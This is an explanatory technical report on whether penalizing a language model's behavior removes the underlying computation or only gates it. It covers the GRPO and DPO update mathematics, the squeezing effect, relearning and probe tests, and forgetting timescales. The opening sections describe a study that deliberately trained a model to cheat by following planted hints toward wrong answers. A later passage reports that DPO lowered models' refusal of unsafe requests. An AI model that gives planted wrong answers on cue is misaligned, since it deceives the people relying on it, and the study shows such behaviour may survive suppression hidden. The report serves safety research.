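# Whether penalized behaviors are removed or only gated after negative reinforcement

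## What removal and gating mean, and how to tell them apart

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring the results of its actions and changing it so that high-scoring actions become more common and low-scoring ones rarer. Psychologists studied this process in animals long before engineers applied it to machines, and AI developers now use it to train large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and software agents. In both animals and machines, penalizing a behavior often makes it rare, but it is harder to establish what changed inside the learner. The mechanism that produced the behavior may be gone, which is removal, or it may be intact but newly blocked, which is gating. If it is only blocked, the behavior could come back.

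He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, deliberately built a case of this kind. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, to cheat on multiple-choice questions. The model learned to choose a wrong option whenever a hint in the prompt pointed to it, such as a remark that a senior MIT researcher had given the answer as E. Such hints flipped 26.1% of the model's otherwise correct answers before this training and 70.3% after it. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on 1,000 new questions with hints, scoring the true answer +1 and the planted answer −1, and the rate fell to 6.6%.

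Two different changes could explain that last number. The model may no longer carry out the steps that lead from a hint to an answer. Or it may still detect the hint and identify the option it names, while a newly trained step blocks that result from affecting the answer. The two models could behave identically on the test questions. A low rate can also come from damage to the model. When He and colleagues applied a different method, gradient ascent, to the smaller model Qwen3-4B, hints flipped only 0.6% of answers, but the model also got just 0.7% of the hinted questions right.

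### How a penalty enters training

A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. In a language model the network itself is the policy, and an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word) or, in many set-ups, a whole answer. The reward is the number that scores the outcome. Most current algorithms do not use the reward raw. They first subtract a baseline, the score one would expect in that situation, and call the remainder the advantage:

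advantage = reward − baseline

Each training step then shifts the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, by an amount proportional to

advantage × (the direction of change that makes the action more likely)

Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a positive advantage makes an action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. A negative update is a step that lowers an action's probability because its advantage was negative.

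Because of the baseline, training can make an answer less likely just because it earned no reward, even if it was not penalized. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in the cheating experiment, samples several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. If four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5. The two successes then get an advantage of +0.5, and the two failures get −0.5, which makes the failures less likely.

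Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group, which here is 0.5, so the failures have an advantage of −1. If an explicit penalty replaces the zeros, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The mean is then 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the failures again have an advantage of −1, and the network receives the same update in both cases. If all four answers get −1, the mean is also −1, so every advantage is zero and the penalty contributes nothing to the update.

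In GRPO, a negative advantage can result from either a penalty or a missing reward, which psychologists distinguish as punishment and extinction. In punishment, a response becomes rarer because something unpleasant follows it. In extinction, it becomes rarer because the reward that used to follow it has stopped. Each has its own experimental literature, which is relevant to what a negative update might do but doesn't carry over directly. Animals may well treat the two differently. *Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment*, a neuroscience study, found that a puff of air punished acting, whereas a missing reward was better understood as reinforcing not acting.

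This report uses "negative reinforcement" as Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) do in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, to mean training that penalizes a model's wrong answers and so makes them less likely. In psychology, the term means strengthening a response by taking something away. For example, a driver buckles up more reliably because buckling stops the chime. Psychologists warn against using the term to mean punishment, which is roughly its machine-learning sense, and *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* describes how often animal trainers confuse the two.

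### A toy network with a gate

Removal means the internal computations behind a behavior are gone, so restoring it takes about as much training as teaching it to a comparable system that never learned it. Gating means the computations remain, but something that training added keeps them from affecting the output, at least in some contexts.

A toy network makes the difference concrete. Let

output = gate × feature

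The feature is a pattern that the network's earlier layers compute. It equals 1 when the network has detected a hint and identified the option the hint names. Suppose that computing it takes thousands of weights. The gate is a single number between 0 and 1 that may depend on the context. An output of 1 means that the network gives the planted answer.

| Network | Feature | Gate during the penalty | Output during the penalty | Output if the gate opens | What retraining must rebuild |
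|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to cheat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | nothing |
| Cheating removed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | thousands of weights |
| Cheating gated | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | one number |
| Never learned to cheat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | thousands of weights |

The output during the penalty is zero if either the feature or the gate is zero, so it can't show which one changed. Because the two are multiplied, raising the missing one back to 1 restores the behavior in either case. The distinction between the cases depends on the assumption that a feature takes far more training to build than a gate takes to open. If a behavior relied on a feature that was trivial to compute, a relearning test would hardly separate removal from gating, and the distinction would matter less.

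Real networks can combine removal and gating. An output of 0.1 can come from an intact feature behind a gate of 0.1, a feature weakened to 0.1 behind an open gate, or a feature at 0.5 behind a gate of 0.2. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) place a middle level between suppressed behavior and true forgetting, where the internal representation is weaker but still there. They reserve "true forgetting" for a model equivalent to one trained from scratch without the data.

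One network can also pass from gating to something close to removal while its output stays the same. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small networks on an artificial grammar and then continued training on sequences that used only some of its rules. The networks soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more training steps before decaying. The same happened in a network trained on English and French and then on English alone. Its French output collapsed well before step 100, but its representations began to decay only around that step. Before the decay began, the network recovered French at once when French text returned; afterward it relearned French far less readily. These networks were trained on a narrower range of text, with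 no penalty, so the experiment shows that the two stages can occur at different times but not how long either lasts under reinforcement learning.

### Four tests, and what each can miss

Output alone cannot show whether a behavior was removed or gated, so researchers retrain the system, move it to a new context, read its internal activity, or compare it with a system that never had the behavior. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, checked several such tests on small language models already known either to lack certain facts or to have them suppressed. The models learned the birth cities of invented people. Some reference models never saw 48 of those people. Other models learned about all of them and then went through unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, with their lower layers frozen. In these suppressed models, the facts were certainly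 still present in the frozen layers.

Kaleem scored each test by how well it separated the suppressed models from the never-taught ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Questions about the birth cities scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Tests that read the internal layers or measured relearning scored between 0.65 and 1.00.

**Speed of relearning.** A relearning test retrains the system on the suppressed behavior and compares its speed with that of a system that never had it. The amount by which relearning beats first learning is called the savings. Large savings suggest that much of the machinery behind the behavior survived, but only if the control is as capable as the system under test and differs only in its history with the behavior. A freshly initialized network does not meet this condition. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training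 data in language models*, trained chess models without training them to predict replies to check. When the researchers put those moves back into the training signal, the most advanced models reached the target level with under 1% of the data that a new network needed, or 3.1 to 7.5% counting the steps that restarted the optimizer. They learned quickly because training on the rest of chess had already taught them most of the skill, not because they were recovering a suppressed one.

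Incomplete forgetting can also be mistaken for relearning savings. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), models that had once learned the facts only partly forgot them and still scored above the controls before relearning began. This initial gap was larger than the savings. The researchers claim only that the savings stayed positive after they adjusted for the gap.

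The result of a retraining test also depends on the data used. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edit to the network suppressed a memorized secret. One step of training on the secret brought it back, but fifty steps on background text from the same domain left its probability below 0.003. A tester who had tried only the background text would have concluded that the edit was robust.

One test is to **change the context**. If the gate depends on context, the behavior should reappear in a different one. Psychologists call this renewal, one of several ways in which extinguished responses recover. A return is strong evidence of gating, but a failure to return is only weak evidence of removal, because the behavior may be gated in every context tried so far. For example, rewording the questions did not expose Kaleem's suppressed models, although the facts were still there. A reappearance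 can also mislead, since a system may produce the behavior afresh from its general abilities. Marosi and Antal also trained chess models on games in which no check ever occurred. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move actually played as the top legal reply 65 to 68% of the time, close to the 68 to 71% for models with full training.

A probe is a simple classifier that tests whether information can be read from a network's internal activations. In the toy network, it would measure the feature directly, regardless of the gate's state. But finding the information does not show that the network would use it. An honest model also has to read a hint to disregard it, so a probe for the planted option might well succeed on a model that had never cheated.

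Probes can also miss traces of knowledge that a model retains. Kaleem applied them to models that had unlearned facts through negative preference optimization, a method that trains a model away from its former answers. On Qwen3-0.6B, the larger of the two models in the study, probes identified the right city for 11 to 17% of the forgotten people, about the same as the 10% for the never-taught model, which suggested that the facts were gone. Yet the unlearned models regained the facts faster than the never-taught model learned them. The separation on relearning was modest, at 0.58 to 0.61, and rests on a single never-taught model, but the same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Small. Kaleem tentatively suggests that the weights may remain close to their earlier solution even when the activations no longer carry a signal that a simple classifier can detect.

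**Comparison with a system that never learned.** A matched model that never learned the information is needed to interpret the other three results, and comparing against it is also a test in itself. A model never trained on facts about a person should have no tendency to rank that person's true birth city below other cities. On Qwen3-0.6B, Kaleem's never-taught model gave the correct city an average log-probability of −11.4 nats (ten nats is a factor of about 22,000). The suppressed models averaged about −70, and the models that had unlearned by negative preference optimization scored 23 to 46 nats below the never-taught model. Part of that drop was general damage, since scores for people absent from every model's training also fell by 10 to 15 nats. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, likewise found that methods that lower the probability of answers overshoot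 and end up far from a model retrained without the data.

Overshoot of this size shows that training added a push against the answer, but not whether the original feature is still there, so the other tests are still needed.

It is hard to get a reference model that never learned the behavior. Retraining a large model from scratch without the relevant data is too expensive, and for many behaviors nobody could say which data to leave out. He and colleagues could compare their penalized model with the original GPT-OSS-20B, but hints already swayed the original on 26.1% of questions, before any training to cheat. The penalized model ended well below that, at 6.6%, and no version that had never followed a hint was available for comparison.

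## What a negative update does to the output probabilities

A network's last step turns scores into probabilities, and a penalty enters the network there. The network computes a logit for each option, a raw score that can be any number, and the softmax function converts all the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_v = exp(z_v) / (sum of exp(z) over all options)

Here z_v is the logit of option v and p_v is its probability. Since all options share one denominator, if one probability falls, at least one other must rise, and it may not be the one the trainer would have chosen.

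### The softmax gradient

Taking logarithms gives log p_y = z_y − log(sum of exp(z)), and the derivative of the last term with respect to a logit z_v is just p_v. So log p_y rises at a rate of 1 − p_y as its own logit rises, and falls at a rate of p_v as another option's logit rises. A training step multiplies these rates by the advantage A and the step size. For a penalized option y, whose advantage is negative, the result is:

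- change in z_y = −step × |A| × (1 − p_y)
- change in z_v = +step × |A| × p_v, for every other option v

These changes add up to zero. The score that y loses goes to the other options in proportion to how likely they already were.

Suppose a model is asked for someone's birthplace and gives Paris a probability of 0.6, London 0.3 and Rome 0.1. The table shows two separate updates from these probabilities, one penalizing Paris and the other penalizing Rome, each with a step size of 1 and an advantage of −1.

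| City | Start | Logit change, penalty on Paris | New probability | Logit change, penalty on Rome | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.60 | −0.4 | 0.44 | +0.6 | 0.71 |
| London | 0.30 | +0.3 | 0.44 | +0.3 | 0.26 |
| Rome | 0.10 | +0.1 | 0.12 | −0.9 | 0.03 |

Penalizing Paris lowers its probability and raises those of both alternatives, roughly as expected. Penalizing Rome also lowers London's probability, from 0.30 to 0.26, even though London wasn't penalized and its logit rose by 0.3, just as it did when Paris was penalized. London's probability falls because Paris's logit rose by 0.6, and only the differences between logits affect the probabilities.

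For small steps, an unpenalized option gains probability exactly when its probability exceeds S − p_y, where S is the sum of the squared probabilities and p_y is the probability of the penalized option. Here S is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. Penalizing Paris makes the threshold 0.46 − 0.6 = −0.14, so every other option gains. Penalizing Rome makes it 0.46 − 0.1 = 0.36, so Paris (0.6) gains and London (0.3) loses. When a model is very confident, S is close to 1, and penalizing an unlikely option lowers every option except the most likely one.

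The threshold therefore depends heavily on where the penalized answers come from. If the model samples them from its own distribution, p_y averages exactly S, so the threshold averages zero. Answers from elsewhere, such as a dataset that people or another model wrote, often have a p_y near zero, which puts the threshold near its maximum.

A penalty lowers an option's logit less when the option is more probable. Rome's logit fell by 0.9 and Paris's by 0.4, and the logit of an option with a probability of 0.99 would fall by 0.01. Zhu and colleagues, who trained reasoning models on penalties alone, derived the same pattern for individual tokens, with an extra factor of p_y because their loss uses the probability instead of its logarithm. They count the weak push on near-certain tokens as an advantage, since wrong answers contain a lot of ordinary grammar that training should leave alone. But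 it also means that each penalty barely changes a bad behavior that the model produces almost every time.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call what happened to London the squeezing effect. They proved that, for a simple classifier with a softmax output, a negative update always lowers the penalized option's probability and raises that of the most likely other option. Among the remaining options, likely ones tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it, though this isn't guaranteed. The tendency is stronger when the distribution is peaked and the penalized option is already rare.

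They illustrated this with a classifier of 50 classes. When every class had a probability of about 0.02, penalizing one spread its probability evenly over the others. They then started from a peaked distribution that favored classes 5 to 11. Penalizing class 11, the most likely class, moved its probability to the other likely classes, 6, 9 and 10. Penalizing class 42, which had a probability of only about 0.00001 to lose, still sharply raised class 11 and lowered every other class, including 6, 9 and 10.

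Language models meet this situation in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (y+) and one rejected (y−). Its loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(β × M), where M = log[π(y+) / π_ref(y+)] − log[π(y−) / π_ref(y−)]

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. M is the margin, meaning how much further the model now favors the preferred answer than the reference did. A training step moves the weights along

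β × σ(−β × M) × [(direction that raises log π(y+)) − (direction that raises log π(y−))]

The term with the minus sign applies a negative update to the rejected answer. The loss depends only on the margin, so it can decrease while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster.

Ren and Sutherland observed this in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, which they trained on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, rephrasings of both, and unrelated text. During DPO, almost all of these became less likely, including the preferred answers. To find where the probability went, they tracked the sequence made of the model's most likely token at each position. Its log-probability rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data), faster than that of the preferred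 answers had risen during ordinary training on them. The most likely tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, and the researchers suggest that this concentration of probability may explain why models trained with DPO sometimes repeat phrases.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied which answers gain probability when the preferred answer loses it, an effect they call likelihood displacement. In their smallest experiment, a model had to agree or disagree with a statement in one token, and they trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that rose most.

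The softmax gradient alone cannot produce this result. When both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, the p_v terms from the positive and negative updates cancel, so the logit of "No" should rise, that of "Never" should fall, and no other logit should move. Razin and colleagues attribute the displacement to how logits are computed. Each logit is the product of the network's final hidden state, which all tokens share, and a vector belonging to the token. DPO shifts the hidden state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Because these vectors are similar, much of what they have in common cancels. The remaining difference can point toward a token with the opposite meaning, which then gains probability.

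The effect can undermine safety training. The same researchers tried to use DPO to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. Both models already refused most of them, so in over 70% of the pairs the preferred and rejected answers were both refusals. Training reduced Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, so the compliant answers must have come from abilities the models already had. But answering a request is such a general ability that this hardly settles whether earlier safety training had removed anything specific.

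A milder version occurs in reinforcement learning. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that under GRPO the probability of correct answers sometimes barely rose or even fell. They attribute this to penalties on wrong answers.

### Proposed remedies

Most remedies weaken the negative update where it does the most harm. Deng and colleagues use the correct answers in each GRPO group to find tokens in the wrong answers whose penalty would make the correct ones less likely, and they reduce the penalty on those tokens. This improved mathematical reasoning in models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues instead filter the data, scoring each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are and keeping the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on the filtered data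 raised refusal rates by more than adding ordinary training on the preferred answers did.

Ren and Sutherland first train the model on both the rejected and the preferred answers, so that the later penalty applies to answers the model is already likely to give. After four epochs of DPO on Qwen1.5-1.8B, the resulting model beat the standard one in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. In his later thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren attributes squeezing to badly applied negative updates, not to negative updates in general.

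Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, compared several of these methods on Pythia-410M. Their own method multiplies the rejected answer's term by a factor that shrinks once the answer's average token probability is very low. They call this factor a gate, but it acts on the training signal and is unrelated to gating inside a network. Of the other methods in the table, DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term on a fixed schedule, IPO aims for a set margin, and Cal-DPO ties the model's implied reward to a fixed target. The table shows changes in log-probability, in nats, from the model before preference training.

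| Method | Margin | Preferred answers | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after training on both answers | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Ren and Sutherland's remedy, training on the rejected answers first, gave unrelated answers some protection here but did not protect the preferred ones. Gate-DPO protected both. It also suppressed the rejected answers far less, by 7.3 nats against 26.35 under plain DPO, calculated by subtracting the margin from the change in the preferred answers. These methods are designed to protect good answers, and they do less to suppress a rejected answer once it has become rare.

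Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, reproduced squeezing with only three classes. They trained a classifier on class 0 and then penalized class 1. The probability of class 2 also fell, and only that of class 0 rose. In their analysis, this happens because a negative update enlarges the model's errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Computing each gradient at slightly shifted output-layer weights counteracts that growth with almost no extra computation. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, a method of this type made preferred answers more likely and stopped the probability of the most confident answers from growing.

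It is less clear how well an account of single steps describes a whole training run. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured, at checkpoints during training, whether the negative part of each update moved the model toward or away from the answers it gave once fully trained. When training consisted only of penalties, the negative part consistently moved the model toward those final answers, as the squeezing account would suggest. Under DPO, on prompts like those in training, most of the movement toward the final answers came from the preferred answers, and the negative part had no clear effect in either direction. On less similar prompts, the negative part moved the model away from the final answers early in training and toward them later. In GRPO and PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, it mostly offset the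 positive updates. Squeezing is therefore well established as the effect of one isolated step, but it may not predict well where a model ends up when rewards and penalties act together.

### Why the signal fades

A model that learns from its own samples receives a penalty only when it produces the penalized behavior. The expected push on an action therefore includes the action's own probability. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, write it as

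expected push on the logit of a = p_a × (reward of a − mean reward)

If the worse of two options earns D less reward than the other and has probability p, its reward is D × (1 − p) below the mean, so the expected push on its logit is −D × p × (1 − p). The better option's logit gets an equal push upward. The push is strongest at p = 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so it is equally weak for a behavior that occurs 99% of the time and one that occurs 1% of the time.

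With a step size of 1, the gap between the two logits widens by 2D × p × (1 − p) per step. Softmax turns that into a fall in p of about 2D × p² × (1 − p)², or roughly 2D × p² once p is small. Equivalently, 1/p grows by about 2D per step, so after t steps

p ≈ 1 / (2Dt)

For D = 1 this gives about 0.5% after 100 steps, 0.05% after 1,000, and one in two million after a million. The probability approaches zero but never reaches it. The gap between the logits grows only as the logarithm of 2Dt. It is about 7.6 after 1,000 steps and 14.5 after a million, so a thousand times more training does not quite double the change in the logits needed to make the two options equally likely again.

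Mei and colleagues proved that, with the plain method, the shortfall in reward cannot shrink faster than this slow 1/t rate, apart from constant factors. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability across actions, makes convergence exponentially fast, but the policy it converges to still gives every action some probability, including the bad ones.

The formula averages over all possible samples, while real training uses only a few at a time. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) shows that, in a simple choice problem with fixed features that meet certain conditions, learning from sampled actions still converges to the best action with any constant step size. But convergence can take a long time. If a behavior has a probability of 0.1% and GRPO samples eight answers per prompt, only about 0.8%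 of the groups will contain it. In the other groups, the behavior contributes nothing to the update. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the rare penalty larger but not more frequent. When one answer in eight scores −1 and the others +1, the penalty is −2.65 instead of −1.75.

Zhu and colleagues see this fading as a natural stopping point that protects the model from overfitting, but it is a limitation if the goal is to remove the behavior. The pressure depends on how often the behavior appears in the output, so it fades as the behavior becomes rare, whether or not the computations that produce the behavior are still there.

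DPO in its usual form keeps penalizing rejected answers even when the model no longer produces them, because they come from a fixed dataset. The weight β × σ(−β × M) shrinks as the margin M grows, but it doesn't depend on how rare the rejected answer is. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment, plain DPO made the rejected answers less likely by 26.35 nats on average, a factor of about 280 billion, with a margin of 14.45. If β is 0.1, the weight at that margin is still 38% of its initial value. A model learning from its own samples would practically never have produced such an answer again. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, also finds that the shrinking weight often fails to restrain the push from rejected answers that are already easy to tell apart from the preferred ones.

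Training on a fixed dataset can thus push the probability of a particular answer far lower than training on the model's own samples would. But the extra pressure applies only to the exact wording in the dataset and whatever the network treats as similar, and much of its visible effect is squeezing.

### The layers behind the logits

The derivations above treat logits as if training could set each one directly. In a real model, layers of shared weights produce the logits, and the proofs largely leave those layers out. Ren and Sutherland hold the features fixed and train only the output layer, as do Luo, Deng and colleagues. The features computed by earlier layers therefore survive any penalty by assumption. Razin and colleagues let the hidden states change, but treat them as independent quantities rather than computing them from the prompt with weights.

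We therefore can't tell removal from gating using this mathematics alone. A penalty that lowers Paris's logit by 0.4 could have weakened the feature that retrieves the city, reduced the output layer's reliance on that feature, or added a new feature that lowers the logit. The probabilities for that prompt would be identical in all three cases. They could differ on other prompts, because a change in shared weights affects any input that uses them. The softmax gradient determines how far each logit should move, but how much each layer contributes to that movement depends on how the gradient travels back through the network.

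## How far a negative update reaches into a network

Backpropagation converts logit changes into weight changes throughout a network. It works backward from the output, computing how a small change at each layer would alter the logits. In the birthplace example, a penalty on Paris changed the logits by −0.4 for Paris, +0.3 for London and +0.1 for Rome. The same penalty can strengthen or weaken a feature in an earlier layer, or leave it unchanged, depending on which cities that feature supports.

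### The push on a hidden unit

A hidden unit is one element of an internal layer. Its activity adds to each option's logit in proportion to an output weight, and the push it receives from an update is

push = sum over all options of (output weight × logit change)

A positive push raises the unit's activity on that prompt and a negative one lowers it. Here is the push on four possible units when the penalty falls on Paris:

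| What the unit might represent | Output weights (Paris, London, Rome) | Push |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is a city | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| The city is north of the Alps | 2, 2, 0 | −0.2 |
| The city is Paris | 2, 0, 0 | −0.8 |
| The city is London | 0, 2, 0 | +0.6 |

The penalty does not push the unit that supports all three cities up or down, because the logit changes add up to zero. A penalty therefore tends to preserve features that the penalized answer shares with its alternatives, but it can weaken a feature that supports only the penalized answer. Enough penalties could in principle silence the Paris-only unit and erase the weights that feed it, which would be removal. If other training still relies on that unit, for example on questions about the capital of France, those updates will strengthen it again.

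A unit that gets no push can still stop supporting Paris, because its output weights change. Each weight changes by the unit's activity times the change in that city's logit. If the shared unit has an activity of 1 and no other weights change, its output weights go from (2, 2, 2) to (1.6, 2.3, 2.1). A second penalty on Paris then gives the unit a push of about +0.37. This push strengthens the feature, which now raises the logits of the other two cities more than that of Paris.

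In the earlier toy network, where output = gate × feature, a gate can shield a feature from a penalty. The push on the feature equals the push on the output multiplied by the gate, so it shrinks as the gate closes. If the gate and the feature both start at 1 and change equally easily, they fall together. If the gate changes ten times as easily, the feature is still at about 0.95 when the gate reaches zero, and after that the penalty no longer changes it. Whether a penalty removes or gates a behavior therefore depends partly on which part of the network can change fastest, which has to be determined by experiment.

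Two studies examined this in larger models. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes "gradient entanglement", in which training tends to move the probabilities of a preferred and a rejected response together when both depend on the weights in similar ways. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the location of a change can matter more than its size. The study fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images with text, on satellite pictures. Training only the last block of layers at a high learning rate changed the weights more than training the whole network at a lower rate, yet the first model retained 83.8% of its accuracy on tasks outside the training and the second only 22.3%.

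### Fast suppression in an artificial grammar

The most detailed evidence on what changes first comes from the grammar experiments of Luo and colleagues, in which networks stopped producing deleted rules long before they lost the corresponding representations. Their grammar builds a sequence of 16 tokens from a single root symbol in four rounds, replacing every symbol with a pair in each round. In the main experiment, each symbol had six interchangeable expansions, much like synonyms. The researchers trained a network on the full grammar for a million steps, then deleted three of the six expansions for every symbol at every level and trained the network on the remaining grammar for up to ten million steps.

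In sequences the network wrote, the rate at which it used a deleted rule fell from one half to nearly zero, first at the lowest level of the grammar and last at the root. Replacing one expansion in a sequence with a deleted synonym barely changed the network's internal representations until the late loss set in.

The third measure tested whether the network still used its representations of the deleted rules. The researchers gave it contexts containing those rules and asked for a continuation that followed the kept ones. Its predictions stayed close to the best possible until the representations began to decay, so the network kept using the deleted rules in its input long after it had stopped producing them. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone would give, but it also suggests a reason the representations survived that has little to do with the suppressed behavior. If a feature is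 used both to process input and to produce output, the two functions may be hard to separate.

A simple account partly explains the speed of the first stage. If the features stay fixed and only the output weights learn, the first training step is proportional to the difference between the old and new target probabilities. This correctly predicted how much longer suppression would take at each level. However, a linear approximation of the network, in which features cannot adapt, matched the network only at the lowest level and was slower at the higher ones. Some features must therefore have changed during the first stage, even though the network still treated deleted and kept synonyms alike.

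Two further tests bear on how to detect a suppressed behavior. In the first, the researchers gave the network half a sequence written partly with deleted rules and let it finish. It almost always continued with kept rules, so including the old behavior in the context rarely brought it back, even though the representations were intact.

In the second, they retrained the network on the full grammar. Between the two stages, it relearned the rules at every level except the lowest faster than a new network learned them. Once the representations had decayed, it relearned only the root rules faster than a new network, and the others more slowly. But relearning had already started to slow while the representations were still intact, because continued training kept making the deleted rules less probable. Slow relearning can therefore come from deeper suppression as well as from removal. These retraining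 results come from a single run.

### Why the representations eventually decay

Luo and colleagues attribute the slow stage to noise. Each training step uses a small random batch of data, so the weights jitter even when the average push on them is zero. The jitter adds up to a random walk, which gradually scrambles any feature that training neither uses nor pushes against.

They tested this by changing the learning rate, the number that sets the size of each step. Their optimizer, Adam, rescales updates so that a weight moves by roughly the learning rate r at every step. If the steps all point the same way, the weight travels a distance of r × t in t steps. If their directions are random, it travels only about r × √t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is then

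- proportional to 1/r under a consistent push
- proportional to 1/r² under noise

Tripling the learning rate should therefore make suppression three times faster and the decay of representations nine times faster. The researchers trained at three learning rates, 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The behavior curves lined up after rescaling time by the learning rate, and the representation curves lined up after rescaling it by the square of the learning rate.

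Continued training against the deleted rules does not explain why their features decayed. The researchers tested this by dropping a token from the loss once its logit was 8 nats below the highest one, which makes it about 3,000 times less likely than the top token. With this "bounded suppression", use of the deleted rules leveled off at a small value, but their representations decayed on the same schedule as before.

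If drift away from the original weights destroys the features, it should be possible to speed up or slow down the loss by acting on the weights directly. Weight decay, a common technique, shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

new weight = old weight − r × λ × old weight

Here λ is a constant that sets the strength. The opposite intervention pulls each weight back toward its value before fine-tuning:

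new weight = old weight + r × λ × (original weight − old weight)

Weight decay and a pull toward the original weights each act over roughly 1/(r × λ) steps, which is 100,000 steps for a learning rate r of 0.0001 and a strength λ of 0.1. Neither changed the speed of suppression, which finished long before then. Weight decay made the representations disappear sooner whenever its timescale was shorter than that of the noise. The pull toward the original weights delayed their loss, and when it was strong enough they survived the entire run. A network held close to its original weights could still stop the behavior completely, so suppression needed only a small change to the weights.

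The replication in natural language used a network of about 34 million parameters, trained on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences. The same two stages appeared when the researchers removed English instead of French, and when they used English and Turkish, which share much less structure than English and French. After long training on English alone, the network relearned French almost as slowly as a network that had only ever seen English, which is close to removal by the definition used here. The researchers also trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for writing code, to use a single formatting style. They saw the separation only in limited cases, so there is little evidence for it in larger models.

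This was supervised training without penalties, so no update specifically targeted the deleted rules, although their logits did fall whenever training raised those of kept tokens. A penalty aimed at one behavior might remove more, because its updates could concentrate on the features that only that behavior uses, as with the Paris-only unit. The noise explanation also applies only to features that the remaining training does not affect. Ordinary training would probably maintain the ability to notice a hint in a question, because that ability is useful for reading in general.

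Reinforcement learning on language models often uses learning rates around 0.000001, a hundred times lower than in the grammar experiments. If the same scaling held for language models, suppression would take a hundred times as many steps, and representations would take ten thousand times as many to decay.

### Forgetting in reinforcement learning

Researchers studying reinforcement learning have mostly tested whether models keep skills that training was not meant to remove. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, using either GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, or supervised fine-tuning on example answers. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their scores on unrelated benchmarks, while the supervised models' scores fell considerably.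 Reinforcement learning also kept internal representations closer to those of the original model, with a similarity score of 0.94, compared with 0.56 for supervised training.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image classifier and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning kept the divergence low because it trains on answers the model already gives. Penalties seem to have played little part, since a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers also stayed close to the original model.

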